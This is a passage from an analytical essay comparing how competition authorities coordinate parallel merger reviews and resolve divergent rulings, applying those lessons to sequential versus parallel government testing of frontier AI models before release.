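- before either side makes a final decision to seek a prohibition

Each consultation comes just before an authority takes a step that would be awkward to reverse, so the authorities can benefit from consulting even if their reviews end on different dates.

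A timing agreement gives the American review a fixed schedule, which the statute does not. The companies promise not to complete the merger until a set time, often 60 to 90 days, after they comply with the second request, and they tell the agency when they expect to comply. They accept the delay because an agency that runs out of time may sue to protect its position. The best practices suggest using these agreements to align the American review with an in-depth review in Brussels. The companies can also ask the Commission for up to 20 more working days, which in the example would move its decision from week 23 to week 27.

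The Commission and the CMA may also suspend their deadlines when a company fails to supply information they have demanded. García Pabón and Hogg describe authorities agreeing a pause with the companies for a different reason, so that several reviews can keep pace with each other.

Joint information requests also save time. Officials from several authorities meet the companies together and agree on what to ask for, or send a single request. The companies then search their files once rather than once for each authority, and the authorities work from the same evidence at the same stage. The best practices encourage joint interviews as well. Much of this depends on the companies having signed waivers.

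If the timetables still do not match, an authority can decide provisionally. Korea's competition authority conditionally approved the merger of Korean Air and Asiana Airlines in February 2022, while authorities in Australia, China, Japan, the EU, the UK and the United States were still reviewing it. The Korean authority had already held about 30 calls with authorities in eight jurisdictions. It postponed the final remedies to a later hearing, when it would know what the others had decided. This avoided a clash but left the companies uncertain for a long time. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice was still negotiating, and the Korean hearing had not taken place.

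### Going first or last

An authority that receives a filing early has more influence over the remedies because the companies have not yet promised anything to anyone else, and later authorities tend to use its decision as a reference point. But its deadline may come before the others have formed a view, so it has less chance to learn from them.

An authority that decides last can read the earlier decisions and ask colleagues what they found. It may also find that the companies have already agreed which factories to sell and to whom, and can offer little else. Some authorities in small countries prefer to decide last anyway, because a remedy obtained by a large authority often solves their problem too. In Argentina, where companies at the time notified mergers after completing them, the authority issued its decision on the merger of the gas producers Praxair and Linde in 2023, six years after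 the companies announced it, and took account of the businesses they had sold elsewhere in the region.

Merging companies can file in whatever order suits them. García Pabón and Hogg describe two strategies. One is to file first where the companies expect quick approval, then show that approval to the next authority as a sign that the deal is harmless. The other is to start where they expect the longest and hardest review, which often means the United States and the EU. Companies can also give each authority different information and use what they know about one review in negotiations over another. Small and new authorities are the most vulnerable to these tactics.

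The American and European authorities promise not to treat companies worse for ignoring the advice on coordination. The Mondaq summary, written for companies, notes that they may benefit more from an early clearance in one jurisdiction than from waiting for a coordinated result.

It is hard to know how often companies manipulate the order. A late filing can be a tactic, or it can mean that the lawyers were still collecting documents, and García Pabón and Hogg give no figures on which is more common. The remedy is much the same in both cases. Companies have much less room for tactics when authorities know about each other's reviews early and have waivers to compare what the companies told them.

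### Grab and Uber: a deal that closed first

None of these tools helps much if companies complete a deal before anyone reviews it. In 2018 the ride-hailing company Grab bought Uber's business in eight Southeast Asian countries. The purchase removed Grab's main rival from much of the region, but no authority reviewed it before it took effect.

Singapore has a voluntary notification system, and Grab and Uber did not notify the competition authority of their merger. The authority opened an investigation after they had completed the deal and ordered temporary measures while it investigated. It concluded that the merger harmed competition and fined both companies. It also banned Grab from tying drivers to its service through exclusivity clauses and made it keep its pre-merger pricing algorithm and commission rates. The authority required the sale of Uber's car rental business to a rival, but it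 did not bring Uber back as a competitor.

The Philippines requires companies to notify deals above a threshold, but this deal fell below it. For the first time, the competition authority used its power to open a case on its own initiative, and it ordered Uber to keep operating separately during the review. The transport regulator then refused to renew Uber's accreditation and told it to stop operating, arguing that Uber would no longer have the staff and support to run a safe service after the sale. The competition authority gave way on this point and eventually approved the deal with remedies the companies had proposed.

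Vietnam's authority approved the merger without conditions, and Indonesia's did not review it because it considered the deal did not meet its criteria. García Pabón and Hogg cite the Philippine case as an example of weak cooperation with both neighbouring authorities and the transport regulator. That seems fair, but better cooperation would have achieved little without a standstill obligation. Uber was already leaving by the time officials could consult each other, and an order to keep a business running is difficult to enforce once its owner has sold it.

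### The 2026 dispute over AISI's access

Reviewers of frontier models face a similar problem, since a developer can release a model before the reviewers have tested it. In autumn 2026, a disagreement over who should test first became a dispute between the American and British governments.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), these are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved organisations.

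AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 to test before release. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did receive access. AISI could presumably try Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, but that model's safeguards would have blocked many of the requests needed to test cyberattack skills. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

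On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

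According to Stan, a senior American official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this was right "because they're American companies", and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The security argument has some force. A model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and every additional group with early access adds some risk of a leak. This supports a head start for the Americans, but its length should depend on how long the urgent repairs take, not on the companies' nationality.

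It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and nobody has published the date it was made. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. In June, the government had used export controls against Anthropic's previous models, so the company had good reason to take an informal request seriously.

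The British response was restrained in public, with AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledging that the institute did not have the model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied for the decision to be changed. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

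Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its access, which he said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

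The evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the British government and the press. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, The Straits Times reported. It is also unclear from the reports whether AISI now starts work at the same time as the American testers or must wait for part of their review.

### Testing one after another or together

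The timing of reviews matters because frontier models follow each other quickly. As an illustration, suppose the American government, AISI and the EU's AI Office each wanted 30 days with a model before release. That is the maximum in the American framework, while AISI and the AI Office have no fixed review period of this kind. The developer would wait 90 days if the three worked one after another, but 30 if they worked at the same time.

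Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that the predecessors of the 5.1 models launched on 9 June 2026. The 5.1 models launched 84 days later, on 1 September, so three successive reviews would have taken slightly longer than the interval between the two generations. If Anthropic had given the 5.1 models to a first reviewer 30 days before that launch, successive reviews would have delayed it to 31 October.

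Under successive reviews, every model would reach customers two months later than under parallel review, giving developers that no government reviews a two-month advantage. Developers need not release new models less often, because the first reviewer can begin on the next model while the third finishes the last one. But if the third reviewer finds a serious weakness and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the first two will have tested an outdated version. With parallel reviews, the developer can collect all the findings and make one set of changes.

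Parallel reviews also have drawbacks. The developer has to support three teams at once, more people see the model early, and no reviewer can build on another's finished results. Reviewers may also struggle with the workload. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 21 days after the 5.1 models, so 30-day reviews of them would have overlapped, and OpenAI released its two models on the same day as Opus 5.5. Some of these models might fall outside a scheme that covers only the most capable ones.

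A staggered start would address much of the American concern with fewer drawbacks. If AISI and the AI Office began ten days after the American testers, all three could finish within 40 days. The American government would have those ten days to look for urgent weaknesses in its own systems. But if it found one that would take months to repair, it would probably want to hold the model back for longer, and an agreed timetable would have to allow for that.

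### Which merger tools would have helped

Merger officials would recognise the dispute as one about filing order. Some of their tools could have eased it without new law, but others work only if the company has to wait. The table shows how each tool might apply to a frontier model.

| Merger tool | Possible use for a frontier model | Does it need a compulsory standstill? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks before notification | The developer tells each reviewer when the model will be ready and who else will test it | No |
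| Agreed consultation points | A government warns its partners before it asks a developer to withhold a model | No |
| Joint information requests | Reviewers send one list of questions and test the same version | No, but each reviewer needs access |
| Timing agreement | The developer promises not to release before a certain date | Not legally, but without one the developer has less reason to sign |
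| Extension of the review | A reviewer gets more days for a difficult model | Yes, unless the developer agrees to wait |
| Stopping the clock | The review period pauses while the developer owes information | Yes |

Consultation points would have addressed the 2026 dispute most directly. If Washington had committed to consulting London before making such a request, the two governments could have argued about how long an American head start should last while Anthropic was still preparing its launch. Early talks would have helped less, but they would have given AISI time to plan around the American tests. Neither tool would have forced the White House to change its mind.

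Extensions and clock-stopping offer AISI very little at present. Companies have to wait when a competition authority stops the clock, but if AISI paused its tests because a developer had not answered a question, the developer could release the model anyway. Timing agreements could be somewhat more useful. Merging companies in the United States sign them partly to avoid a lawsuit, which AISI cannot threaten, but a developer might still promise a date to keep a good relationship with the government or to get useful test results.

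A standstill also preserves a foreign authority's chance to review a deal before it closes. If an American agency asked two merging companies not to file in Brussels until it had finished, they could agree, but they still could not complete the deal until the Commission had cleared it. AISI has no equivalent protection. Parliament could create a standstill for frontier models, but a developer might then release its models later in Britain or not at all. Merging companies sometimes make the same threat to small jurisdictions, and according to García Pabón and Hogg, the authorities generally reach the same result as they would have without it. Britain is a large market for AI, so the threat might have little effect there too, but no government has yet tested this with a frontier model.

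## Different rulings on the same deal

Authorities can share evidence and coordinate their timing but still reach different decisions on the same merger. Most of these divergent rulings cause no trouble. When Veolia bought Suez, Chile and Ecuador cleared the deal without conditions, while the Commission, the CMA and the Australian authority made the companies sell assets. The companies could comply with all five decisions. Rulings conflict only if the companies cannot comply with all of them and still complete the deal. The clearest example is when one country approves a merger and another prohibits it, unless the companies can leave the second country out of the deal.

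García Pabón and Hogg give three reasons why authorities rule differently on the same deal: market facts differ, laws differ, and authorities interpret similar evidence differently. They consider all three legitimate. They think differences in interpretation cause most of the conflicts, and differences in market facts are the least worrying.

### Facts, law and judgement

Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot is an example of different facts leading to different findings. The CMA and the Commission considered similar theories of harm but applied them to different markets. Robot vacuums had been on sale in Britain for about 20 years without catching on, so the CMA expected the market to stay small and concluded that Amazon had no incentive to harm competitors. The Commission provisionally found such an incentive in four continental countries.

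The CMA cleared the deal in its first phase, when a realistic prospect of harm is enough to open an in-depth review, so it must have been fairly confident. The Commission investigated for longer, which may explain some of the difference. Different facts may have justified the different rulings, but the deal still collapsed in Britain too, where the CMA had no objection to it.

Differences in fact and differences in judgement are not always easy to separate. Chile's authority cleared Walmart's purchase of Cornershop because only about 1% of shopping took place online and Walmart's competitors were planning similar delivery services. Mexico's authority prohibited the deal after finding high barriers to entry and widespread distrust of online platforms. These findings reflect differences between the two countries, but the Mexican officials also chose to define the market narrowly, which left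 Cornershop as the only company in some regions. The Chilean officials left the definition open.

Britain and New Zealand ruled differently on the purchase of the K-Y brand of lubricants by Reckitt Benckiser, a British consumer goods company, because their laws allowed different remedies. More than ten authorities reviewed the deal in 2014 and 2015. Those in Britain and New Zealand defined the same markets, applied the same legal test and found the same harm. Britain's CMA approved the deal after the companies agreed to license the British K-Y business to another firm for eight years. New Zealand's authority refused clearance because its Commerce Act allowed only structural remedies and the companies had none to offer. Better cooperation would not have helped, because the two authorities already agreed on everything except the remedies they could legally accept.

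Laws also differ on what counts as harm. Switzerland asks whether a merger creates or strengthens a dominant position, while most countries now ask more broadly whether it would reduce competition. Australia and New Zealand may count cost savings in a merger's favour even if customers don't benefit directly. The Commission counts only savings that reach consumers, and Canada abolished its efficiency defence in 2023.

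Finally, officials can read the same material differently, even within one authority. When Global Business Travel Group bought its competitor CWT, the CMA's panel first found serious concerns and considered prohibiting the deal. Two panel members then changed their minds, and the CMA cleared the deal unconditionally, according to Global Legal Post's *Has UK intervention risk dropped for global deals?* (2026). Since officials can change their minds within one investigation, it is not surprising that two authorities sometimes reach different decisions.

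### GE and Honeywell, 2001

In October 2000 General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell, a maker of aircraft electronics and small engines, for about $42 billion. Both companies were American, but the European Commission had jurisdiction because their combined worldwide sales exceeded €5 billion and each had sales of more than €250 million in the EU (European Commission, 2001).

The American review finished first. On 2 May 2001 the US Department of Justice announced an agreement in principle with the companies. The department's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between General Electric and Honeywell* (2001) describes the two problems it had found. GE and Honeywell together made most of the engines in American military helicopters, and they were two of only three firms authorised to service a Honeywell engine common in business jets. The companies agreed to sell Honeywell's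 helicopter engine business, which had revenues of about $200 million a year, and to authorise a new firm to service the business jet engine.

The DOJ did not object to the rest of the deal. García Pabón and Hogg report that the department found intense competition among aircraft suppliers, financially strong rivals, and customers who won deep discounts on engines. GE also owned a business that bought aircraft, but that business's share of purchases was too small to shut out other suppliers.

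The companies had notified the Commission on 5 February, and it opened an in-depth review on 1 March, according to European Sources Online's *EU prohibits US merger, July 2001* (2001). The Commission's theory started from GE's strength in engines for large commercial jets. After the merger, GE could offer aircraft makers a package of its engines and Honeywell's electronics and other equipment, which no rival had a wide enough range to match. Rivals would lose orders and eventually leave the market, and customers would then pay higher prices. GE's financial power and its own aircraft purchases would add to the pressure on rivals. Competition lawyers call this a conglomerate effect, because it comes from combining products that customers buy together rather than products that compete.

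The same discount could thus count for or against the merger. The DOJ saw better products at lower prices as what competition law is meant to encourage. The Commission accepted that packages might be cheap at first but expected them to drive out the rivals whose competition kept prices low. Which agency was right depended on whether those rivals would find partners and match the offer or give up, and nobody could verify that in 2001.

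GE offered remedies, some of them after the deadline, but the Commission judged them insufficient and prohibited the merger on 3 July 2001. *European Union Blocks $43 Billion GE-Honeywell Deal* (Security Sales & Integration, 2001) reported that this was the first time Europe had stopped a deal the United States had approved. Europe and the United States had already quarrelled over Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas. General Electric (2001) complained that the United States, Canada and nearly a dozen other jurisdictions had approved the acquisition with few conditions or none.

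Charles James, the head of the DOJ's antitrust division, replied on the same day that the law should "protect competition, not competitors". But he also said in the US Department of Justice's *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision* (2001) that the two authorities had consulted extensively throughout and had assessed market conditions in similar ways, so poor communication was evidently not the cause. The OECD's *Merger Enforcement and International Co-operation* (2001), a paper for a meeting in May, two months before the prohibition, had quoted the EU's competition commissioner, Mario Monti, as saying that transatlantic cooperation was "substantially reducing the risk of divergent or incoherent rulings". He may well have been right about the average case. Cooperation let each authority understand the other's theory early but gave neither a reason to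 adopt it.

GE and Honeywell appealed in September 2001, and the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, ruled on 14 December 2005. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2005) reported that the court found manifest errors in parts of the Commission's analysis. Baxter, Dethmers and Dodoo (2006) describe the court's criticism of the conglomerate theory as severe. An authority that relies on how a merged company will behave needs convincing evidence that the company is likely to behave that way.

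The court still upheld the prohibition. The two companies competed directly in three markets, listed in a Commission statement that a Dutch website republished as *Europees Hof bevestigt verbod op fusie tussen General Electric en Honeywell*. The merger would have created a worldwide monopoly in engines for large regional jets, and dominant positions in engines for corporate jets and in small marine gas turbines. Under the Court of First Instance's judgment in *General Electric Company v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Commission must prohibit a merger that would cause serious harm in even one market. The American approval was no defence, because the Commission applies EU law independently of foreign authorities' conclusions.

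The court upheld the prohibition because of ordinary overlaps between the two companies, which the DOJ had looked for too, although the case is famous as a clash over conglomerate effects. García Pabón and Hogg note that the DOJ had placed Honeywell's engines for small regional and corporate jets in a separate market from GE's, so part of the dispute was about which engines compete with each other. Bidding records and interviews with aircraft makers can help to answer that question, and the companies might have removed the overlaps by selling businesses. The ruling came in 2005, four years after the deal had ended, so it could only help later companies.

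### Microsoft and Activision, 2023

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of Call of Duty, for about $69 billion. The CMA and the Commission both concluded that the deal would harm competition in cloud gaming, a young market in which players stream games from remote servers. Microsoft already had an estimated 60% to 70% of this market. If it owned Activision's games, it could withhold them from competing streaming services.

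Microsoft offered the CMA and the Commission the same remedy. For ten years, people who had acquired an Activision game would be able to stream it on the cloud service of their choice, and the services would pay no royalties. The CMA rejected the offer and prohibited the merger on 26 April 2023, but the Commission accepted it and approved the merger on 15 May.

The Commission compared the promise with the situation at the time, when Activision was not licensing its games to cloud services, so the promise would give players something they did not have. The CMA compared it with what competition might produce if the companies stayed apart. In its view, the licences suited some ways of selling games but not others, such as subscriptions to a whole library. It also thought they did too little for services that wanted to use an operating system other than Microsoft's Windows. Officials would also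 have had to supervise the terms for ten years in a fast-changing market.

In the United States, the FTC asked a federal court to stop the companies from merging while its own case went ahead. The judge refused in July 2023. She found that the FTC was unlikely to prove harm, partly because Microsoft had already signed agreements to bring Activision's games to Nintendo and several cloud services. This left the CMA as the only authority still blocking the deal.

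Microsoft appealed against the British decision, but in August 2023 it also proposed a different deal, in which Ubisoft, a French publisher, would receive the cloud streaming rights to Activision's games. The transfer covered existing games and those released over the next 15 years. It excluded the European Economic Area, where Microsoft's promises to the Commission continued to apply. The CMA approved this version with conditions on 13 October, and the companies completed the merger the same day.

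The second deal was much closer to the structural remedies that the CMA preferred. Microsoft had first offered to keep control of the games and promised to share them, but it now gave up control of the streaming rights in Britain to another company. Global Legal Post notes that the CMA was also under political pressure and facing a court challenge when it cleared the second deal. Some people saw the episode as a climbdown, which is probably too simple, though it is hard to tell from outside how much the pressure contributed to the approval.

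For almost five months, though, the British and European rulings conflicted. The two regulators had the same theory of harm and similar evidence, so exchanging more documents would have done little to prevent this. They disagreed about how much risk to accept that a promise would fail.

### Getty and Shutterstock, 2026

Getty Images and Shutterstock, two American companies that license photographs and video, agreed to merge on 6 January 2025. Both sell stock content (ready-made material for advertisements and websites) and editorial content (such as pictures of news, sport and celebrities). The combined business was expected to be worth about $3.7 billion.

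Shutterstock (2025) announced that April that the DOJ had issued a second request. The CMA opened its formal review in August and reported in October that it had concerns about editorial content in the UK and stock content worldwide (CMA's *Phase 1 Full text decision* (2025)). The companies offered to sell Shutterstock's whole editorial business. For British stock customers, they offered price caps and promises about the product range, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition Regulatory Newsletter* (2026). The CMA was not satisfied with the offer for stock customers and began an in-depth investigation on 3 November.

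Over the following months, the CMA collected written answers from 54 outside companies and organisations, spoke to 21, read competitors' internal documents and commissioned a survey of customers for stock content. It then dropped its concern about stock content, concluding that competition from image generators, Adobe and Canva would restrain the merged company. Image generators had improved during the investigation, and a quarter of the customers surveyed expected to use AI considerably more within two years. Adobe and Canva, which sell stock images alongside design software, were also growing.

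AI did not do the same for editorial content, because a newspaper needs a real photograph of yesterday's match. British media also wanted British sport, news and celebrities, and only a few suppliers covered the full range. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026) puts the companies' combined share of British editorial sales above 50%, and on some measures above 70%. The companies estimated their share at between 30% and 40%.

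The CMA published these provisional findings on 19 February 2026. Four days later, Getty Images (2026) announced that the DOJ had ended its review without conditions and said it hoped the CMA would reach the same conclusion. The companies now offered to sell only Backgrid and Splash, two Shutterstock brands that specialise in celebrity pictures. None of the outside parties the CMA consulted thought this would be enough. On 15 May the CMA approved the merger on condition that Shutterstock sold its entire editorial business, which the companies had offered to sell in the autumn.

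On 30 June Getty announced that it would call off the merger because of this condition (Singh, *Getty Images scraps $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock over UK scrutiny*, Reuters). The merger agreement did not oblige Getty to accept the condition, according to Alliance News' *Getty terminates Shutterstock merger over UK competition conditions* (2026).

The companies could have complied with both the British and American rulings by selling Shutterstock's editorial business before merging. The CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) calls the withdrawal "ultimately a commercial choice" and reports that talks with potential buyers were well advanced. The companies had expected the merger to save $150 million to $200 million a year, mainly in stock content, which the sale would not have affected. They had also described editorial content as peripheral to Shutterstock's business.

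This supports the CMA's account, although an authority has an obvious interest in denying that it killed a deal. The condition probably mattered indirectly, because it gave Getty a contractual way out of a merger that may have become less attractive as AI image generators spread. One analyst quoted by Singh doubted that the merger would have done more than hold off the competition for a while. A divergent ruling can therefore help end a deal even when the companies could have complied with it.

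It is harder to say why the two authorities differed, because the companies' announcement gives no reasons for the American decision. The DOJ may have found more competition in the US market for editorial pictures, or it may have judged similar evidence more leniently. The American Economic Liberties Project's *DOJ Rubber Stamps Another Monopoly in Getty-Shutterstock* (2026), a campaign group's statement, argues that the DOJ ignored the risk of lower royalties for photographers. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which of the three sources explains the difference.

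### How common conflict is

Most parallel reviews end less dramatically. Since Britain left the EU's merger system, the CMA and the Commission have often examined the same deals, and Ford and Egerton-Doyle (2023) counted 20 such cases decided since February 2021. García Pabón and Hogg report the results:

| Outcome | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Both authorities cleared the deal unconditionally | 10 |
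| Both cleared it with remedies that covered both jurisdictions | 5 |
| The rulings diverged but were compatible | 4 |
| Not accounted for in the summary | 1 |

The remaining case is probably Microsoft's purchase of Activision, the best-known conflict of the period, but García Pabón and Hogg do not name it.

On that reading, one deal in 20 led to a conflict. This makes cooperation look somewhat better than it was, because half of the deals raised no concerns at either authority and so didn't test whether the two could agree. Among the ten that did raise concerns, the authorities reached matching results in five. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, one conflict in 20 would be consistent with a true rate of anything from below 1% to about 25%. And the two authorities had worked within the same EU system until the end of 2020, so they probably agree more often than, say,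 the American and Chinese authorities do.

An older estimate covering more of the world comes from Capobianco, Davies and Ennis (2014), whom García Pabón and Hogg also cite. They put the value of deals that received "in some way inconsistent" treatment between 2000 and 2014 at around $100 billion. Companies worldwide reportedly agreed mergers and acquisitions worth $3.4 trillion in 1999 alone, according to the OECD paper of 2001. If later years were at all similar, inconsistent treatment affected well under 1% of merger activity by value.

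But the estimate measures the size of the deals, not the number of disputes or the cost of the inconsistency. GE and Honeywell's $42 billion merger alone would make up over two-fifths of it. "Inconsistent" also covers more than conflicting rulings, so the estimate may include deals that went ahead without much difficulty. Neither study can count the mergers that companies never proposed because they expected one authority to object. Both suggest that open conflict is rare, but the larger cases show that it can be very expensive.

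### Likely disagreements over a frontier model

There seems to be no published case of two governments reaching opposite findings about the same frontier model before its release. The three reasons merger authorities reach different rulings are still a reasonable guide to what governments might disagree about. The grouping below is an inference from the merger cases.

Differences in the facts should matter less for AI models than for mergers, because every reviewer can test the same model. But the risk of releasing it can still vary by country. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the United States had a head start and its hospitals have already repaired the flaws, but British hospitals have not, release is riskier in Britain. A safeguard may also work well in English and badly in Polish. Sharing test results would not make governments' decisions the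 same, and need not, but it would let each government see why the other had decided differently.

Differences in law would probably cause more trouble. The American framework selects models with a classified benchmark of cyber skills, while the EU's AI Act covers systemic risks in general. The Commission could therefore object to a risk that the American reviewers had no mandate to examine. The agencies' powers also differ, as they did in the K-Y case. AISI and the AI Office might agree that a safeguard is too weak, but only the Commission could restrict the model.

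Under the third heading, reviewers would have similar evidence and interpret it differently. Here it helps to separate three kinds of dispute.

The simplest kind of disagreement is about measurement. Two institutes may disagree about whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, often because the team that reports it can gave the model better tools or more attempts. This resembles the question in merger review of which jet engines compete with each other, and shared evidence should usually settle it. The two teams can exchange methods and repeat each other's tests on the same version of the model.

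A dispute about consequences is harder to settle. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. One government may expect defenders to benefit most and favour early release, while another expects attackers to move faster. They can accept all the same test results and still disagree, just as the DOJ and the Commission could both accept that GE would offer cheaper packages. Data on how quickly organisations install repairs would reduce the disagreement, but some would remain because it rests on forecasts that could only be checked later.

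The third kind of dispute is about whether a safeguard is good enough, and it resembles the one over Microsoft's licences. A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and skilled testers might need 40 hours to get around the refusals. One reviewer may find this acceptable for a model with useful medical abilities. Another may object that a determined group would be willing to spend 40 hours. Both reviewers accept the test result but differ in how much risk they are willing to take.

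The table applies the same question to each kind of disagreement.

| Disagreement | Closest merger case | Would shared evidence settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model poses different risks in different countries | Amazon and iRobot | No, but it would explain the difference |
| Reviewers have different mandates or powers | Reckitt Benckiser and K-Y | No; legislators would have to act |
| Tests give different results | GE and Honeywell, on which engines compete | Usually |
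| Reviewers expect different consequences | GE and Honeywell, on packages | Partly |
| Reviewers differ on whether a safeguard is adequate | Microsoft and Activision | Only the part about how well it works |

A dispute will probably mix several of these, and officials may believe they are arguing about evidence when they are arguing about how much risk to accept. To find out, each reviewer could write down, before they compare notes, its estimate of the chance that the release leads to a serious incident within a year and the highest chance it would accept.

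Suppose two governments would both accept a 1% risk from releasing a model, but one estimates the risk at 0.3% and the other at 3%. They should exchange evidence, because they would agree about release if their estimates converged. If both estimate the risk at 1%, but one would accept 2% and the other only 0.5%, another month of joint testing is unlikely to bring agreement unless it changes the estimate a good deal. They would do better to discuss stronger safeguards or a narrower release. These estimates would be rough, and governments might not want to put the risk they would accept in writing, but even approximate numbers would help them decide whether to compare evidence or negotiate the conditions of release.

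The reviewers should also record the date of their evidence. The CMA's concern about stock images faded within four months of the start of its in-depth review, largely because AI had improved. Findings about a frontier model may become outdated even faster, as users discover new ways to get around its safeguards or competitors release models with the same abilities. Two governments that test a model a few months apart could reach opposite conclusions, each correct at the time of testing.

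## Whose decision prevails when authorities disagree

If one competition authority approves a merger and another prohibits it, no higher body can choose between them. The prohibition usually prevails because the companies need every approval.

### Why the strictest authority usually decides a merger

A prohibition legally applies only in the territory of the authority that issued it. But it also stops the deal elsewhere, because a buyer that acquires a company's shares gets control of everything the company owns, in every country at once. GE could not have owned Honeywell in America and left it independent in Europe, since aircraft makers on both continents bought the same engines.

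The authority that blocks a merger may be outside the companies' home countries. Breinlich, Nocke and Schutz (2016), in *International Aspects of Merger Policy*, mention the Dutch company Akzo Nobel's attempt to buy Metlac, an Italian company. Several authorities cleared the purchase, including Germany's, but the British authority blocked it in 2012. In 1996 the European Commission blocked a merger of the South African platinum businesses of Gencor and Lonrho, even though the companies' home authority had cleared it.

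García Pabón and Hogg observe that the overall outcome usually matches the most conservative individual decision. According to the legal handbook *Representing Parties in Mergers Subject to Multijurisdictional Review*, then FTC chairman Timothy Muris warned of this possibility in December 2001, five months after the GE decision. Hartley (2026) calls this pattern a "most restrictive regulator" equilibrium in *The International Antitrust Paradox*. In his data on large cross-border mergers, a few jurisdictions have a disproportionate influence on the outcome.

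Not every authority can block a merger in practice. If a small country objects to a worldwide deal, the companies may leave that country and complete the deal anyway. Breinlich, Nocke and Schutz (2018), in *Merger Policy in a Quantitative Model of International Trade*, know of no American merger that the US authorities approved and Canada blocked. According to García Pabón and Hogg, the country's share of the merging companies' sales matters most. A small country can therefore stop a regional merger more easily than a global one.

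Companies can sometimes satisfy the strictest authority without giving up the deal. Some authorities approve a merger on condition that it exclude that authority's country, which the companies may do by selling the local business to someone else so that the merged company never owns it. This works for a supermarket chain with its own shops and warehouses in each country, but is much harder for a company that supplies the whole world from one factory. The companies may also decide the smaller deal is not worth having, as Getty did.

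### How errors add up when everyone must approve

Authorities make mistakes, so giving each of them a veto is less safe than it looks. A small calculation with invented error rates illustrates how the mistakes add up.

Suppose that every merger or frontier model is either harmless everywhere or harmful everywhere, and that n authorities each review it. Each authority blocks a harmless case with probability a and approves a harmful one with probability b. Each authority's errors are statistically independent of the others'.

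Suppose each of n authorities has probability a of blocking a harmless case and probability b of approving a harmful one, and that their errors are independent. If all n must approve, the chance that at least one blocks a harmless case is 1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that all of them approve a harmful one is b<sup>n</sup>.

A single authority might stop 5% of harmless cases and let through 30% of harmful ones. If five such authorities review each case independently and any one of them can block it, they let through only 0.24% of harmful cases but stop 22.6% of harmless ones.

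Economists have used this kind of calculation since the 1980s to study how organisations choose projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general form, in which a project needs k approvals out of n. The best k depends on how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, how common bad projects are, and how much damage they do. With the five authorities here, requiring only four approvals would stop 2.3% of harmless cases and let through 3.1% of harmful ones. Requiring all five would be better only if the harmful cases, taken together, could do more than seven times as much damage as the harmless ones do good. That seems unlikely for ordinary mergers, but it is easier to imagine for models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

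No authority can impose a four-out-of-five rule, because each applies its own law, but authorities could still change how they use their vetoes. *Multi-jurisdictional merger control accounting for decisional errors* (Dryden and Dubowitz, 2024) examines a case in which half of all mergers are harmful and each authority is wrong 25% of the time. With three independent authorities, the overall error rate is 29.7%, and there are 37 wrongful prohibitions for every wrongful approval. With ten, the error rate approaches 50% because the authorities block nearly every merger.

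Dryden and Dubowitz suggest that authorities should be surer of their findings before they block a deal that others are also reviewing. They reason that a veto changes the outcome only when everyone else has approved, and that there is then a fair chance the lone objector is wrong. If each of the three authorities blocked only when it was at least 74% confident of harm, instead of 50%, the overall error rate would fall to 17.7%, which is lower than one authority could achieve alone. Having each authority sit out about 30% of reviews would help much less, leaving the error rate at 27%.

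Both economists work for Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that advises merging companies, and their conclusion would suit its clients. Their arithmetic is sound, but they treat a wrongful approval and a wrongful prohibition as equally bad. An authority that considers wrongful approvals much worse should raise its threshold far less.

The calculations also leave out disagreements in which neither authority is mistaken. A merger can lower prices in one country and raise them in another, so two authorities can disagree and both be right about their own consumers. In a two-country case described in the 2016 survey by Breinlich and colleagues, mutual vetoes stop every merger that does more harm than good overall. But they also stop mergers that help one country a great deal and hurt the other slightly, so the authorities would block too many mergers even if they never made a mistake.

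The survey also describes a solution proposed by the economist Luís Cabral. Countries that expect to review many mergers could each accept small losses from a merger that benefits them as a group, on the understanding that the others will do the same next time.

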